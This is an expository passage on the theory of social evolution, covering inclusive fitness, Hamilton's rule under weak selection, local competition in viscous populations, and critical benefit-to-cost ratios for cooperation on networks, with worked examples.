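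The same assumption makes it possible to analyse more complicated life histories. Wild and Koykka (2014), in *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry*, ask when a young animal should stay at home for a season to help its mother. They change one individual's behaviour, let all its relatives behave normally, and add up the effects. In their simpler model, a newborn survives with probability $p$ without help and $q$ with it. Breeders survive the season with probability $\sigma$ and helpers with probability $s$, and a surviving helper inherits the territory if its mother dies. Mothers take a new mate each season, so the newborn is the helper's half-sibling. The terms add up to the condition

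$$\tfrac14(q - p) + s(p + \sigma) > 1.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.7$ and $s = 0.8$, the left side is $0.05 + 0.96 = 1.01$. The helper's own prospects are slightly worse than if it had left, but its half-sibling's better survival compensates for this. Wild and Koykka's simulations confirmed the model's predictions.

### When a small difference changes behaviour abruptly

The marginal form can fail even when mutants differ very little from everyone else. In *The Taylor-Frank method cannot be applied to some biologically important, continuous fitness functions*, Schonmann, Boyd and Vicente (2012) consider groups whose members repeatedly contribute to a common good. A mutant gives slightly more than the usual amount, but continues only if enough others in its group do the same.

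Suppose each unit of extra giving costs 1 and would bring an individual 3 if all its companions gave it too. Mutants keep giving extra for ten rounds if at least half of their companions are mutants, and otherwise stop after one round. Consider two populations, both with $r = 0.2$:

- A fifth of every mutant's companions are mutants. All mutants stop after one round, and their advantage per unit is $-1 + 0.2 \times 3 = -0.4$. They decline.
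- A fifth of mutants have only mutants as companions, and the rest have none. The average advantage per unit is $0.2 \times 10 \times (3 - 1) - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$. They spread.

Halving the extra amount halves both figures but changes neither sign. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the full distribution of mutants among groups, not just relatedness. Under weak selection, this distribution still comes from the neutral process. In one model where it is known, mutants invade if $-\ln(1 - c/b) < r\ln T$ when the number of rounds $T$ is large. If the benefit is five times the cost, relatedness of about 0.05 is enough with 100 rounds, whereas a single round would require 0.2.

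The example depends on individuals detecting an arbitrarily small difference in what others give. If they sometimes misjudge it, their response to a sufficiently small difference should be gradual, and the marginal form should work again. But the problem would remain for mutations that change behaviour by a noticeable amount. Schonmann and colleagues point out that conditional cooperation of this kind is common in models of human evolution.

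### How strong selection can be

Mullon and Lehmann, in *The robustness of the weak selection approximation for the evolution of altruism* (2014), compared the approximation with an exact solution. Their population consists of infinitely many patches, each with $N$ adults. An altruist pays $c$ and provides a benefit $b$, shared equally among its neighbours on the patch. One adult on each patch dies at a time, and offspring compete for its place, after a fraction $m$ of all offspring have moved to other patches. Under weak selection, altruism spreads if

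$$\frac{c}{b} < \frac{1 - m}{N + 1 - m},$$

which already allows for competition between neighbours.

With two adults per patch, one offspring in ten moving away and $c = 1$, their exact formula gives these break-even benefits:

| Selection strength $\delta$ | Benefit needed |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 3.26 |
| 0.2 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 4.14 |
| 0.8 | 7.53 |
| 1 | No benefit is enough |

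Here $\delta$ is the fraction of its offspring that an altruist loses if nobody helps it. At $\delta = 0.2$, which is a substantial cost biologically, the approximation is only about 4% too low. For patches of two, the error in the threshold value of $c/b$ is at most $4\delta^2(1-m)/(3-m)^2$. This error shrinks as patch size or migration increases. This fits earlier simulations that Mullon and Lehmann review, in which neutral relatedness worked well at $\delta = 0.01$ and in some cases up to 0.2.

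The weak-selection approximation always errs by overestimating how well altruism of this kind does. The first altruist on a patch has no altruistic neighbours, so it has to leave descendants there by luck before any of them can benefit from one another's help. Stronger selection makes this less likely, and at $\delta = 1$ the first altruist has no offspring at all. If altruism fails under weak selection, it is unlikely to succeed under strong selection. A prediction that it will spread is less reliable, especially if $b$ is only just large enough.

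These results are for additive payoffs and two alleles. Mullon and Lehmann cite work on well-mixed populations with more than two alleles, where the ranking of the alleles usually changed between weak and strong selection. Roca and colleagues simulated games on lattices and on networks where a few individuals have very many neighbours. Under strong selection, the network had quite different effects on games in which players do best by matching their partner and games in which they do best by doing the opposite. Under weak selection, the effects were small and much more alike. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) reports more encouraging results for moderate selection. In its simulations, the qualitative conclusions held as $\delta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.5, although the point at which selection changed direction moved.

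### Weak selection in a large population

How small $\delta$ has to be also depends on population size. Consider an allele that raises fitness by 0.1% in every circumstance. In a population of 100, a single copy takes over with probability 0.0105, barely more than the 0.01 for a neutral allele. In a population of 100,000, the probability is 0.001, which is a hundred times that of a neutral allele. If $s$ is the fitness advantage, the probability is close to $1/N + s/2$ in the small population and close to $s$ in the large one.

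Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, show that these approximations come from taking two limits in different orders. Letting selection become weak before the population becomes large gives $1/N + s/2$, and the reverse order gives $s$. Selection favours an allele with a constant advantage in either case, but in a game the order can determine whether selection favours cooperation.

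Suppose partners meet at random, cooperating costs $c = 1$, and each player gets a bonus of $d = 4$ when both cooperate. Cooperators do worse than defectors when they make up less than a quarter of the population and better when they make up more. If we take the limit of weak selection before the limit of a large population, the one-third rule applies, and a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant because $d > 3c$. If we take the large-population limit first, a lone cooperator is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, however large the bonus is.

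In a population of 10,000 with $\delta = 0.0001$, a lone cooperator is about 13% more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. With $\delta = 0.01$, it is more than 30,000 times less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. When $\delta = 0.0001$, chance can carry cooperators past the tipping point of 2,500 almost as easily as if there were no selection, but when $\delta = 0.01$, selection nearly always eliminates them before they reach it. The one-third rule is reliable only when $N\delta$ is small, and a 1% effect on fitness in a population this large makes $N\delta$ equal to 100.

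Comparing cooperators with defectors avoids this difficulty. Sample and Allen find that the condition for $\rho_C > \rho_D$ is the same in both orders, which in this game is $d > 2c$. When this condition holds, a lone defector is less likely to take over a population of cooperators than a lone cooperator is to take over a population of defectors, even if the cooperator has almost no chance.

### Whether an individual has an inclusive fitness

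Small trait differences are also central to a dispute about what inclusive fitness is. Hamilton credited each effect on reproduction to the individual whose behaviour caused it. Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak objected in 2016 that nobody can assign effects this way when they do not add. They concluded that "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual" (quoted by Birch). Birch adds a case in which the effect of help depends on the recipient's genes. An animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to the predator, and so benefits less from the calls of others.

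Birch accepts the objection as it applies to the total effects of behaviour, but replies that one can instead define inclusive fitness by the effects of a slight change in behaviour. If an animal calls with probability $q + \varepsilon$ instead of $q$, the effects on its own reproduction and its neighbours' are proportional to $\varepsilon$. The interaction between its extra calls and its neighbours' extra calls is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is small enough to ignore.

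Critics think this justifies one doubtful assumption with another. Birch's answer relies on Hamilton's view, taken from Fisher, that complex adaptations evolve by many small steps. Fisher compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A tiny turn of the knob in a random direction has about a 50% chance of improving the focus, while a large turn will probably overshoot. If a mutation affects many traits, the chance of improvement falls even faster as the mutation gets larger.

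Motoo Kimura pointed out that mutations with small benefits often disappear by chance, so the mutations that become established tend to have larger effects than Fisher thought. H. Allen Orr then showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be large and the later ones small. Birch's defence therefore applies better to the later refinement of a social behaviour than to its origin.

Birch also argues that cumulative adaptation needs a consistent standard of improvement. He imagines a social strategy that first evolves to benefit the actor, then to help its relatives, and finally to help them at lower cost. The actor's own reproduction falls during the middle stage, but at every stage selection favours exactly those mutations that raise inclusive fitness. The argument works, but which behaviour counts as better can change even when the weight given to relatives stays the same. In the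 guarding game with $r = \tfrac12$, more guarding is an improvement when others guard 30% of the time and a change for the worse when they guard 70%.

In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), Levin and Grafen make a more practical case for inclusive fitness. They concede that counting offspring predicts gene frequencies in more situations, but offspring counts include the effects of help that an animal does not control, and they are hard to use in the field. Suppose a few animals get the chance to help a relative. Helpers have one offspring fewer than uninvolved animals, recipients have three more, and a pedigree gives $r = \tfrac12$. Then $rb - c = 0.5$, and the tendency to help spreads, even though the helpers have the fewest offspring. To reach this conclusion from offspring counts instead, a biologist would need to know which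 recipients carry the allele for helping, because a carrier that never had the chance to help looks like a non-carrier.

This shows what field biologists would lose by giving up inclusive fitness, but it doesn't answer Allen and Nowak's question about how to define an individual's inclusive fitness when effects do not add. Levin and Grafen also admit that researchers usually can't test whether animals maximise inclusive fitness, since that would require the same missing genetic information. They treat maximisation as a working hypothesis, which they consider well supported by the research it has produced.

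Levin and Grafen expect the approximation to hold in most populations near equilibrium, even with synergy, because a mutant rarely departs from normal behaviour and a related partner is unlikely to do so on the same occasion. A recent change in the environment can undermine the approximation by leaving a population far from equilibrium, with a lot of genetic variation in behaviour. A more direct warning sign for field biologists is that partners' unusual acts tend to coincide. This suggests that individuals are following a few sharply different strategies. If payoffs are also far from additive, inclusive fitness may give the wrong answer. Levin and Grafen think this error is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene more often controls a whole behaviour.

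## Counting competition between neighbours

When individuals stay near where they were born, their neighbours are often relatives, but they also compete for the same places. To apply Hamilton's rule there, one has to work out who loses a place when help lets a neighbour have more offspring, and how closely the losers are related to the helper.

Hamilton noted in 1964 that an altruistic gene would spread more slowly if every group had a fixed capacity for reproduction. The Canadian mathematician Peter Taylor recounts in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* that by 1971 Hamilton thought a population with only short-range movement and no room to expand was "rather hostile to altruism". In 1992 Taylor calculated how strongly these conditions work against altruism.

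### Why the dispersal rate drops out

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, considers a very large population divided into patches, each with room for $n$ breeding females. In his simplest version they reproduce asexually, and each generation goes as follows:

1. A helper gives up $c$ offspring and adds $b$ in total, shared equally among all $n$ females on its patch, itself included.
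2. The females have many offspring and die.
3. Each offspring moves to a distant patch with probability $m$.
4. The offspring on each patch, native and immigrant, compete for the $n$ places.

Selection is weak. Let $R$ be a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, counting her own. Helping adds $b$ offspring with relatedness $R$ and removes $c$ with relatedness 1. The net $b - c$ extra offspring stay on the patch with probability $1-m$ and displace others there. A displaced offspring was born on the patch with probability $1-m$, in which case its average relatedness to the helper is $R$. Otherwise it is an unrelated immigrant. Extra offspring that leave displace only strangers. Writing $h = (1-m)^2$, helping spreads if

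$$-c + bR - h(b-c)R > 0.$$

To find $R$, pick two offspring born on the same patch. With probability $1/n$ they have the same mother and a relatedness of 1. Otherwise they have different mothers, who were both born on this patch with probability $h$ and then have relatedness $R$ themselves. So

$$R = \frac1n + \frac{n-1}{n}\,hR, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R = \frac{1}{n-(n-1)h}.$$

The condition for helping rearranges to $bR(1-h) > c(1-hR)$. The equation for $R$ implies that $1-hR = nR(1-h)$, so $R(1-h)$ cancels from both sides and leaves

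$$b > nc.$$

The dispersal rate no longer appears in the condition. Helping spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit, $b/n$, is greater than its cost, which would also be true among strangers.

For example, let $n = 10$, $m = 0.1$ and $c = 1$. Then $h = 0.81$ and $R = 1/(10 - 7.29) = 0.369$. If $b = 5$, then $bR$ is 1.85, which seems to justify the cost. But of the four extra offspring, 3.6 stay at home, and each displaces an offspring with an average relatedness of $0.9 \times 0.369 = 0.332$. This takes away 1.20, and the total is $-1 + 1.85 - 1.20 = -0.35$. The total reaches zero only at $b = 10$, as it does at every other dispersal rate:

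| Dispersal rate $m$ | $R$ | Break-even $b$ if one ignores competition | True break-even $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.848 | 1.18 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.369 | 2.71 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 7.75 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The cancellation is easier to understand if we leave out the helper's own offspring. At $m = 0.1$, the helper's relatedness to the offspring of another female on the patch is $hR = 0.299$. Its average relatedness to the offspring they displace, on the patch or elsewhere, is also $hR$. Helping a neighbour therefore replaces one set of offspring with another that is equally related to the helper. When offspring disperse less, both values rise equally.

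Taylor found the same threshold for sexual species, both diploid and haplodiploid. He was trying to explain a result from computer simulations by David Wilson and two colleagues. In the simulations, breeding females on a grid helped their neighbours and left offspring nearby. Neighbours became close relatives, as expected, but clusters of altruists could not export their extra offspring to the rest of the grid, and selfish neighbours easily invaded them. Altruism did no better than in a completely mixed population, however far offspring moved.

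In his other 1992 paper, Taylor proved a similar result for an infinite lattice with one breeder at each site. He distinguished genetic closeness, which is relatedness, from competitive closeness, which measures how much a neighbour's offspring compete with the actor's relatives. If all sites are alike and full, the two balance exactly. Plants that drop their seeds nearby should then compete with their neighbours as hard as they would with unrelated plants.

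The balance can fail if pollen and seeds travel different distances. In one of Taylor's examples, plants stand in a row, seeds stay where they fall, and pollen sometimes reaches the next plant. Helping a plant two or more places away then lowers the helper's inclusive fitness, even if the help does not directly reduce the helper's own reproduction.

### Two ways to correct the rule

Taylor corrects for competition by subtracting the displaced relatives. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) instead keeps the rule in its usual form and measures relatedness against the local competitors rather than the whole population. In Taylor's model, the helper's relatedness to a neighbour's offspring then becomes

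$$\frac{hR - hR}{1 - hR} = 0,$$

so the rule correctly gives no reason to help neighbours. Either correction works, but using both would count the competition twice.

Taylor's result rules out altruism only when cost is measured in offspring born, as Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter point out in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (2007), so the common summary that "altruism cannot evolve in viscous populations" is too strong. Hamilton counted offspring that reach adulthood. Suppose $b = 10.5$ in the example with ten females. The helper gives up 1 offspring and gets back 1.05, a slight gain in births. But the crowding it causes reduces the survival of its own offspring by the equivalent of 0.77 births, for a net loss of 0.72. The other nine females together gain 2.52 after allowing for crowding, so the help is altruism in Hamilton's sense. The helper's relatedness to their offspring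 is 0.299, and the help satisfies Hamilton's rule because $0.299 \times 2.52 = 0.75$ is greater than 0.72.

The rule therefore holds under local competition as long as $b$ and $c$ are effects on fitness, but it fails if they are numbers of chicks or seeds.

### What makes helping worthwhile again

Taylor's model assumes that all adults die at the same time, that offspring disperse individually, and that every site is occupied. Relaxing any of these assumptions can allow selection to favour helping.

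If some adults survive from one breeding season to the next, an individual's neighbours may include its parents or its grown offspring. Survival therefore raises relatedness between the adults who help one another, without an equal rise in competition between relatives. Lehmann and colleagues work this out for a very long row of individuals that help their two nearest neighbours, where each adult survives a season with probability $s$. If helping costs $c$ per neighbour and gives each neighbour $b$, it spreads when

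$$\frac bc > 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt s}.$$

If no adults survive to the next generation, no benefit is large enough for altruism to spread. The ratio of benefit to cost has to exceed 3 if a quarter of adults survive, about 2.1 if 81% do, and 2 if nearly all do. Overlapping generations also explain why altruism could spread in Mullon and Lehmann's patches of two adults, where only one adult died at a time and the break-even benefit was 3.22 under weak selection. If both had died together, altruism would have failed at any benefit, because the helper received none of it.

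Offspring that disperse in groups with their relatives can still help them at their destination, while the group competes with strangers. If such groups kept relatedness at 0.369 in Taylor's example while all their competitors were unrelated, the break-even benefit would fall from 10 to 2.71. Individual dispersal can't lower the break-even benefit because it reduces relatedness as fast as it reduces competition between relatives.

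Room to expand favours helping because an extra offspring that finds an empty place displaces nobody. In the same example, if vacancies halved the number of relatives displaced, helping would spread at a benefit of about 3.9. Taylor expected this advantage to be temporary in any one location, since the empty places fill up. For altruism to keep spreading, altruists must reach new areas with room to grow.

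The timing of help also matters. Suppose each of the ten females in Taylor's model has five young, who can help one another just before they disperse. The threshold is still $b > 10c$, but 50 individuals now share the benefit, so a helper gets back as little as a fifth of what it gives up, which makes the help altruistic by any definition. Taylor concluded that such altruism evolves most easily just before individuals mix.

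Competition between relatives may even occur under conditions that favour helping. In the first model by Wild and Koykka, a young animal that stayed at home could inherit its mother's territory only if it helped her. In their second, a newborn can inherit too, but an older helper outranks it and drives it out. With the survival figures used earlier, the inclusive fitness gain from helping rises from 0.01 to about 0.10. Displacing a half-sibling reduces the helper's inclusive fitness by only 0.02, which is small compared with the difference between inheriting a territory, now worth 1.67 newborns, and wandering in search of one, worth 0.71.

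### Fighting wasps and sharing bacteria

In Taylor's model, dispersal changes relatedness and competition together. An experiment or a comparison between species can separate them. Taylor's condition also works with any relatedness $r$ in place of $R$:

$$r\,[\,b - h(b-c)\,] > c.$$

Here $h$ is the scale of competition, which runs from 0 if extra offspring compete with the whole population to 1 if they compete only with the group that received the help. If the benefit is five times the cost, relatedness must exceed 0.2 at $h = 0$, 0.33 at $h = 0.5$ and 0.71 at $h = 0.9$. At $h = 1$ it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

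Wingless male fig wasps are close to that limit. They hatch inside a fig and compete for the females there before the females fly away. Males of some species have armoured bodies and cut off one another's limbs and heads with their huge mandibles. West, Pen and Griffin, in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, present them as an extreme case where competition between relatives cancels kin selection for altruism. If $h$ is 1, relatedness should make no difference to how much the males fight, although Hamilton had expected less fighting in species whose males were more closely related.

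Biologists tested this with 25 species from Malaysian figs. They scored each male's injuries from 0 to 8, with half a point for a lost antenna and 8 for a lost head. They estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, since mothers produce a larger share of daughters when few of them lay eggs in the same fig. After allowing for the species' shared ancestry, they found no significant relationship between injuries and relatedness. The number of females that developed in each fig explained 28% of the variation in injuries. Males had fewer injuries in species with more females per fig, presumably because each female was less worth fighting over.

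The result fits the theory, but the evidence against an effect of relatedness is limited. The study estimated relatedness indirectly and had only 16 independent comparisons after correcting for ancestry, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that brothers in some species rarely share a fig. This can't be the whole explanation, because other biologists have found that fighting between brothers evolved at least four times in the wasps that pollinate figs.

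The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules called siderophores, which collect iron that the cells could not otherwise use. Kümmerli (2010) describes this as cooperation because neighbouring cells can use the iron too. In a 2004 experiment, biologists mixed cells that produce siderophores with cells that do not, and varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately. They started each group from one clone for high relatedness or two for low relatedness. To make competition local, they took the same number of bacteria from every group for the next round, so a group gained nothing by growing well. To make it global, they mixed the groups together before sampling, so groups that grew well contributed more bacteria.

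High relatedness led to more siderophore production, and local competition led to less. Relatedness also mattered less when competition was local, which the formula also predicts. With $b = 5c$, the left side falls from $5rc$ at $h = 0$ to $rc$ at $h = 1$. This experiment is stronger evidence than the wasps provide, because the experimenters set both relatedness and the scale of competition.

Local competition should also favour harming neighbours, because the places they lose go to others nearby, including the actor's relatives. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues found that spiteful strains of the same bacterium did better when competition was local.

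Some biologists think local competition also explains why relatedness fails to predict helping in meerkats and several bird species. They may be right, but to show it they would have to measure the scale of competition in those species. Without those measurements, biologists could use local competition to explain away any failure of kin selection.

### Networks where everyone has *k* neighbours

A network lets us specify exactly who competes with whom. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, study networks where everyone has $k$ neighbours and plays the donation game with each of them, so a cooperator pays $kc$ in total. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to their fitness. If selection is weak and the population is much larger than $k$, selection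 favours cooperation when

$$\frac bc > k.$$

An exact derivation is difficult because a growing cluster of cooperators breaks up into complicated shapes. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks how often cooperators are next to cooperators and ignores larger patterns. Let $q_{C|C}$ be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and $q_{C|D}$ the chance that a defector's neighbour does. As with relatedness, under weak selection one can calculate these chances as if payoffs had no effect.

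When a cooperator's offspring takes a dead defector's place, it is linked to its parent and, on average, to $(k-1)\,q_{C|D}$ other cooperators. When a defector's offspring takes a dead cooperator's place, an average of $(k-1)\,q_{C|C}$ links between cooperators disappear. Gains and losses balance when

$$(k-1)(q_{C|C} - q_{C|D}) = 1.$$

Suppose an individual dies, and one cooperator and one defector compete for its place. Each has $k-1$ other neighbours, and by the equation above the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. The dead individual contributed equally to both their payoffs. So the cooperator receives on average $b$ more than the defector but loses $kc$ by cooperating, and it has the advantage if $b > kc$.

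For example, if each individual has four neighbours and a fifth of the population cooperates, a cooperator has on average 1.4 cooperators among its other three neighbours, and a defector has 0.4. If $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, the cooperator's payoff is $7 - 4 = 3$ and the defector's is 2. If $b = 3$, the payoffs are 0.2 and 1.2.

Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite branching network with no loops. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) notes that it ignores neighbours of neighbours and so does not apply to networks with triangles, where two of an individual's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked their rule by simulating populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs per setting. A ratio above $k$ was necessary but not always sufficient, and the rule was more accurate in the larger population.

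For networks with enough symmetry, there is an exact condition for any population size $N$. Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), derived it by adding up inclusive fitness effects:

$$\frac bc > \frac{N-2}{N/k - 2}.$$

With $N = 100$ and $k = 4$, this is $98/23 = 4.26$. With $k = 3$, it is 3.4 in a population of 36 but 6 in a population of 10. If everyone has at least $N/2$ neighbours, cooperation can't succeed at any benefit. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the formula gives $-(N-1)$, or $-4$ for a population of five. A negative ratio means harm instead of help, and $-(N-1)$ is the condition given earlier for harming random companions.

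The condition holds with or without triangles, but it requires a network that looks the same from every individual's position, as a ring does. Grafen and Archetti (2008) later relaxed this requirement. Taylor and colleagues tested the formula on networks of 6 to 20 individuals with three neighbours each, running 10,000 simulations per setting. The formula accurately predicted where cooperation began to succeed. The cost in these simulations was 0.1, so the formula works even when selection is not extremely weak.

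### Why the order of birth and death matters

Under birth-death updating, an individual first reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Cooperation always fails under this update rule.

When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. The defector, however, also receives help from the cooperator beside it. Both therefore receive the same help on average, but only the cooperator loses fitness by helping. Under death-birth updating, the competitors for a vacant place are usually two steps apart, so a cooperator can help its neighbours without helping its rival.

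Relatedness shows the same thing in more detail. Grafen, in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* (2007), calculated it for a ring of $N$ individuals. Immediate neighbours have a relatedness of $(N-5)/(N+1)$, and relatedness falls with distance until it becomes negative. In a ring of 11 it is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.1 at two steps, −0.2 at three, −0.4 at four and −0.5 at five. Suppose a cooperator helps the neighbour on its right:

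| | Death first | Birth first |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses when that neighbour has more offspring | The cooperator's left neighbour (0.5) and the individual three steps to its right (−0.2) | The cooperator itself (1) and the individual two steps to its right (0.1) |
| Value of an extra offspring for the neighbour | $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$ | $0.5 - 0.55 = -0.05$ |
| Cost of one fewer offspring for the cooperator | $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ |
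| Cooperation succeeds if | $0.35\,b > 0.9\,c$, or $b/c > 2.57$ | $-0.05\,b > 0.5\,c$, which is impossible |

Each subtracted number is the average relatedness of the individuals who lose. In the row for cost, it is the average relatedness of those who gain when the cooperator has fewer offspring. The exact formula also gives 2.57 for this ring. When birth comes first, the neighbour's offspring may replace the cooperator that helped it, so the help has a negative value even before its cost is counted.

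Taylor and colleagues showed that under birth-death updating the inclusive fitness effect is proportional to $-b - (N-1)c$, regardless of the network or whom the cooperator helps. The same is true in a randomly mixing population, so Taylor's 1992 cancellation result also holds on finite networks. Under death-birth updating, cooperation does best when individuals help those whom their own offspring are most likely to replace.

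Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied imitation updating, where a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. Cooperation then requires $b/c > k + 2$. Lehmann and colleagues argue that the threshold is higher because keeping one's strategy is like leaving an offspring that does not disperse, which increases competition between relatives.

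When studying a real population, the life cycle is therefore as important as who meets whom. In a large network where each individual has four neighbours, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 4 under one replacement rule and 6 under another, while under a third cooperation is not favoured at any ratio. In another model, a lattice with some empty places, rare cooperators increase when the ratio exceeds $k^2/(k-1)$, or 5.33 for four neighbours.

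### Whether this is kin selection

By Grafen's formula, neighbours in a ring of 101 have a relatedness of 0.94, whereas $1/k$ is 0.5. So $1/k$ is not the relatedness between neighbours, although Ohtsuki and colleagues noted a "beautiful similarity" between $b/c > k$ and Hamilton's $b/c > 1/r$, and suggested that the number of neighbours is an inverse measure of social relatedness. Putting 0.94 and the game's payoffs straight into Hamilton's rule would give a threshold of 1.06, but the true threshold is 2.04. As Grafen stresses, one first has to derive the fitness costs and benefits, which are not the $b$ and $c$ of the game.

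Lehmann and colleagues concluded that "evolutionary graph theory falls squarely into inclusive fitness theory". They argued that cooperation evolves on networks because offspring stay near their parents and generations overlap, both of which make neighbours relatives. Peter Taylor, Day and Wild agreed that the main process was interaction between relatives who had not dispersed far. Game theorists resisted this conclusion. Christine Taylor and Nowak accepted that inclusive fitness provides fairly general methods, but denied that this makes kin selection the driving force behind all cooperation.

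The inclusive fitness theorists were right about the mathematics. They derived the thresholds exactly for symmetric networks, where Ohtsuki and colleagues had mostly relied on an approximation, and they explained why birth-death updating fails to favour cooperation. Kin selection does operate on these networks, if the term means that carriers help other carriers because they share ancestors. When people copy one another's strategies, the shared ancestor is whoever used the strategy first. This stretches the everyday meaning of kin but doesn't change the calculation.

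The work on networks was still informative, because knowing that relatedness matters would not have told anyone that the threshold is $k$, or that it depends so heavily on whether death or birth comes first. Lehmann and colleagues doubted that any simple formula, including their own, could cover all life cycles. The derivations of the equivalence also assume additive payoffs, weak selection and a network that looks the same from every position, whereas in most real networks some individuals have many more neighbours than others.

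## Calculating the threshold for any network

Theorists long had to rely on simulations, approximations and a few solved special cases for networks in which some individuals have more neighbours than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen et al., 2017) introduced an exact method that works for any network. It gives the critical ratio $(b/c)^*$, the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation. The basic version assumes weak selection, a donation game, a fixed network and death-birth updating. An individual's payoff is the average from its games with each neighbour, so a cooperator's total cost is $c$ however many neighbours it has.

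### The procedure

The method traces ancestry backwards. Without selection, a new individual is equally likely to be the offspring of any of its neighbours, so an ancestral line is a random walk on the network. Two lines meet at a common ancestor, and the expected number of steps until they meet is the coalescence time.

1. Write down the step probabilities. $p_{ij}$ is the chance that a line at $i$ moves to $j$. If $i$ has three equally strong links, each neighbour has a chance of 1/3. If some links are stronger, the chances are proportional to their strength.
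2. Solve for the coalescence times $\tau_{ij}$. These are zero when $i = j$, and otherwise
$$\tau_{ij} = 1 + \tfrac12 \sum_k \left(p_{ik}\,\tau_{kj} + p_{jk}\,\tau_{ik}\right).$$
At each step, one of the two lines moves, each with probability ½. The 1 counts that step, and the sum is the expected time left after it.
3. Average over short walks. Pick a starting individual with probability $\pi_i$, its share of all link ends in the network, and walk $n$ steps. The average coalescence time between the two ends of the walk is $t_n$. The method needs $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$.
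4. Compute
$$\left(\frac bc\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1}.$$

If $t_3$ is smaller than $t_1$, the ratio is negative, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation, and selection can favour spite. If $t_3$ equals $t_1$, selection favours neither cooperation nor spite.

### Why competitors are two steps away

Coalescence times also measure how long two individuals differ in type. Suppose one cooperator appears at a random place among defectors, and the population then drifts without selection for an average of $T$ steps until one type has taken over. During that time, individuals $i$ and $j$ have different types for an average of $\tau_{ij}$ steps and the same type for $T - \tau_{ij}$.

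Since the competitors for a vacant place are two steps apart, a cooperator has to do better than an individual two steps away:

$$-cT + b(T - t_1) > -c(T - t_2) + b(T - t_3).$$

On the left, the cooperator always pays the cost, and gets help when its neighbour is also a cooperator. On the right, the competitor pays only when it is also a cooperator, and gets help from its own neighbours, which are three steps from the first cooperator. $T$ cancels, leaving $b(t_3 - t_1) > c\,t_2$. The left side is now the extra help a cooperator receives compared with its competitors, and the right side is the extra cost it pays.

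### A path of four individuals

Number the individuals 1 to 4 along the path. Its two halves mirror each other, so there are only four different coalescence times:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tau_{12} &= 1 + \tfrac14\tau_{13}, & \tau_{23} &= 1 + \tfrac12\tau_{13},\\
\tau_{13} &= 1 + \tfrac12\tau_{23} + \tfrac14(\tau_{12} + \tau_{14}), & \tau_{14} &= 1 + \tau_{13}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation comes from considering lines that start at 1 and 2. If the line at 1 moves, it can only go to 2, where the lines meet. If the line at 2 moves, it is equally likely to go to 1, where they meet, or to 3. After one step, the lines are therefore at 1 and 3 with probability ¼, and otherwise have met.

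Substituting the other three equations into the one for $\tau_{13}$ gives $\tau_{13} = 2 + \tfrac{9}{16}\tau_{13}$, so $\tau_{13} = 32/7$, and the other three values follow from it. The last three columns show how often a walk of each length starts and ends at each kind of pair.

| Ends of the walk | Coalescence time | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same individual | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
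| An end and its neighbour | 15/7 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The middle pair | 23/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Two individuals two apart | 32/7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both ends of the path | 39/7 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

Multiplying each time by its share and adding up each column gives $t_1 = 53/21$, $t_2 = 32/21$ and $t_3 = 61/21$. The threshold is

$$\left(\frac bc\right)^* = \frac{32}{61 - 53} = 4.$$

The average number of neighbours is only 1.5, so the rule $b/c > k$ would be far too optimistic here.

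The same quantities give the fixation probability of a cooperator that starts at a random place:

$$\rho_C \approx \frac1N + \frac{\delta}{2N}\left[b(t_3 - t_1) - c\,t_2\right].$$

With $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.2505, compared with 0.25 for a neutral mutant.

### Stars, joined stars and close partners

On a star, a line always moves from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so a walk of one or three steps always connects the hub with a leaf. All leaves are alike, so $t_3 = t_1$ and there is no threshold. This is because the leaves compete for the hub's place when it dies, and the hub was their only neighbour. They all received the same help from it, but the cooperators among them also paid a cost. When a leaf dies, the hub fills its place without competition.

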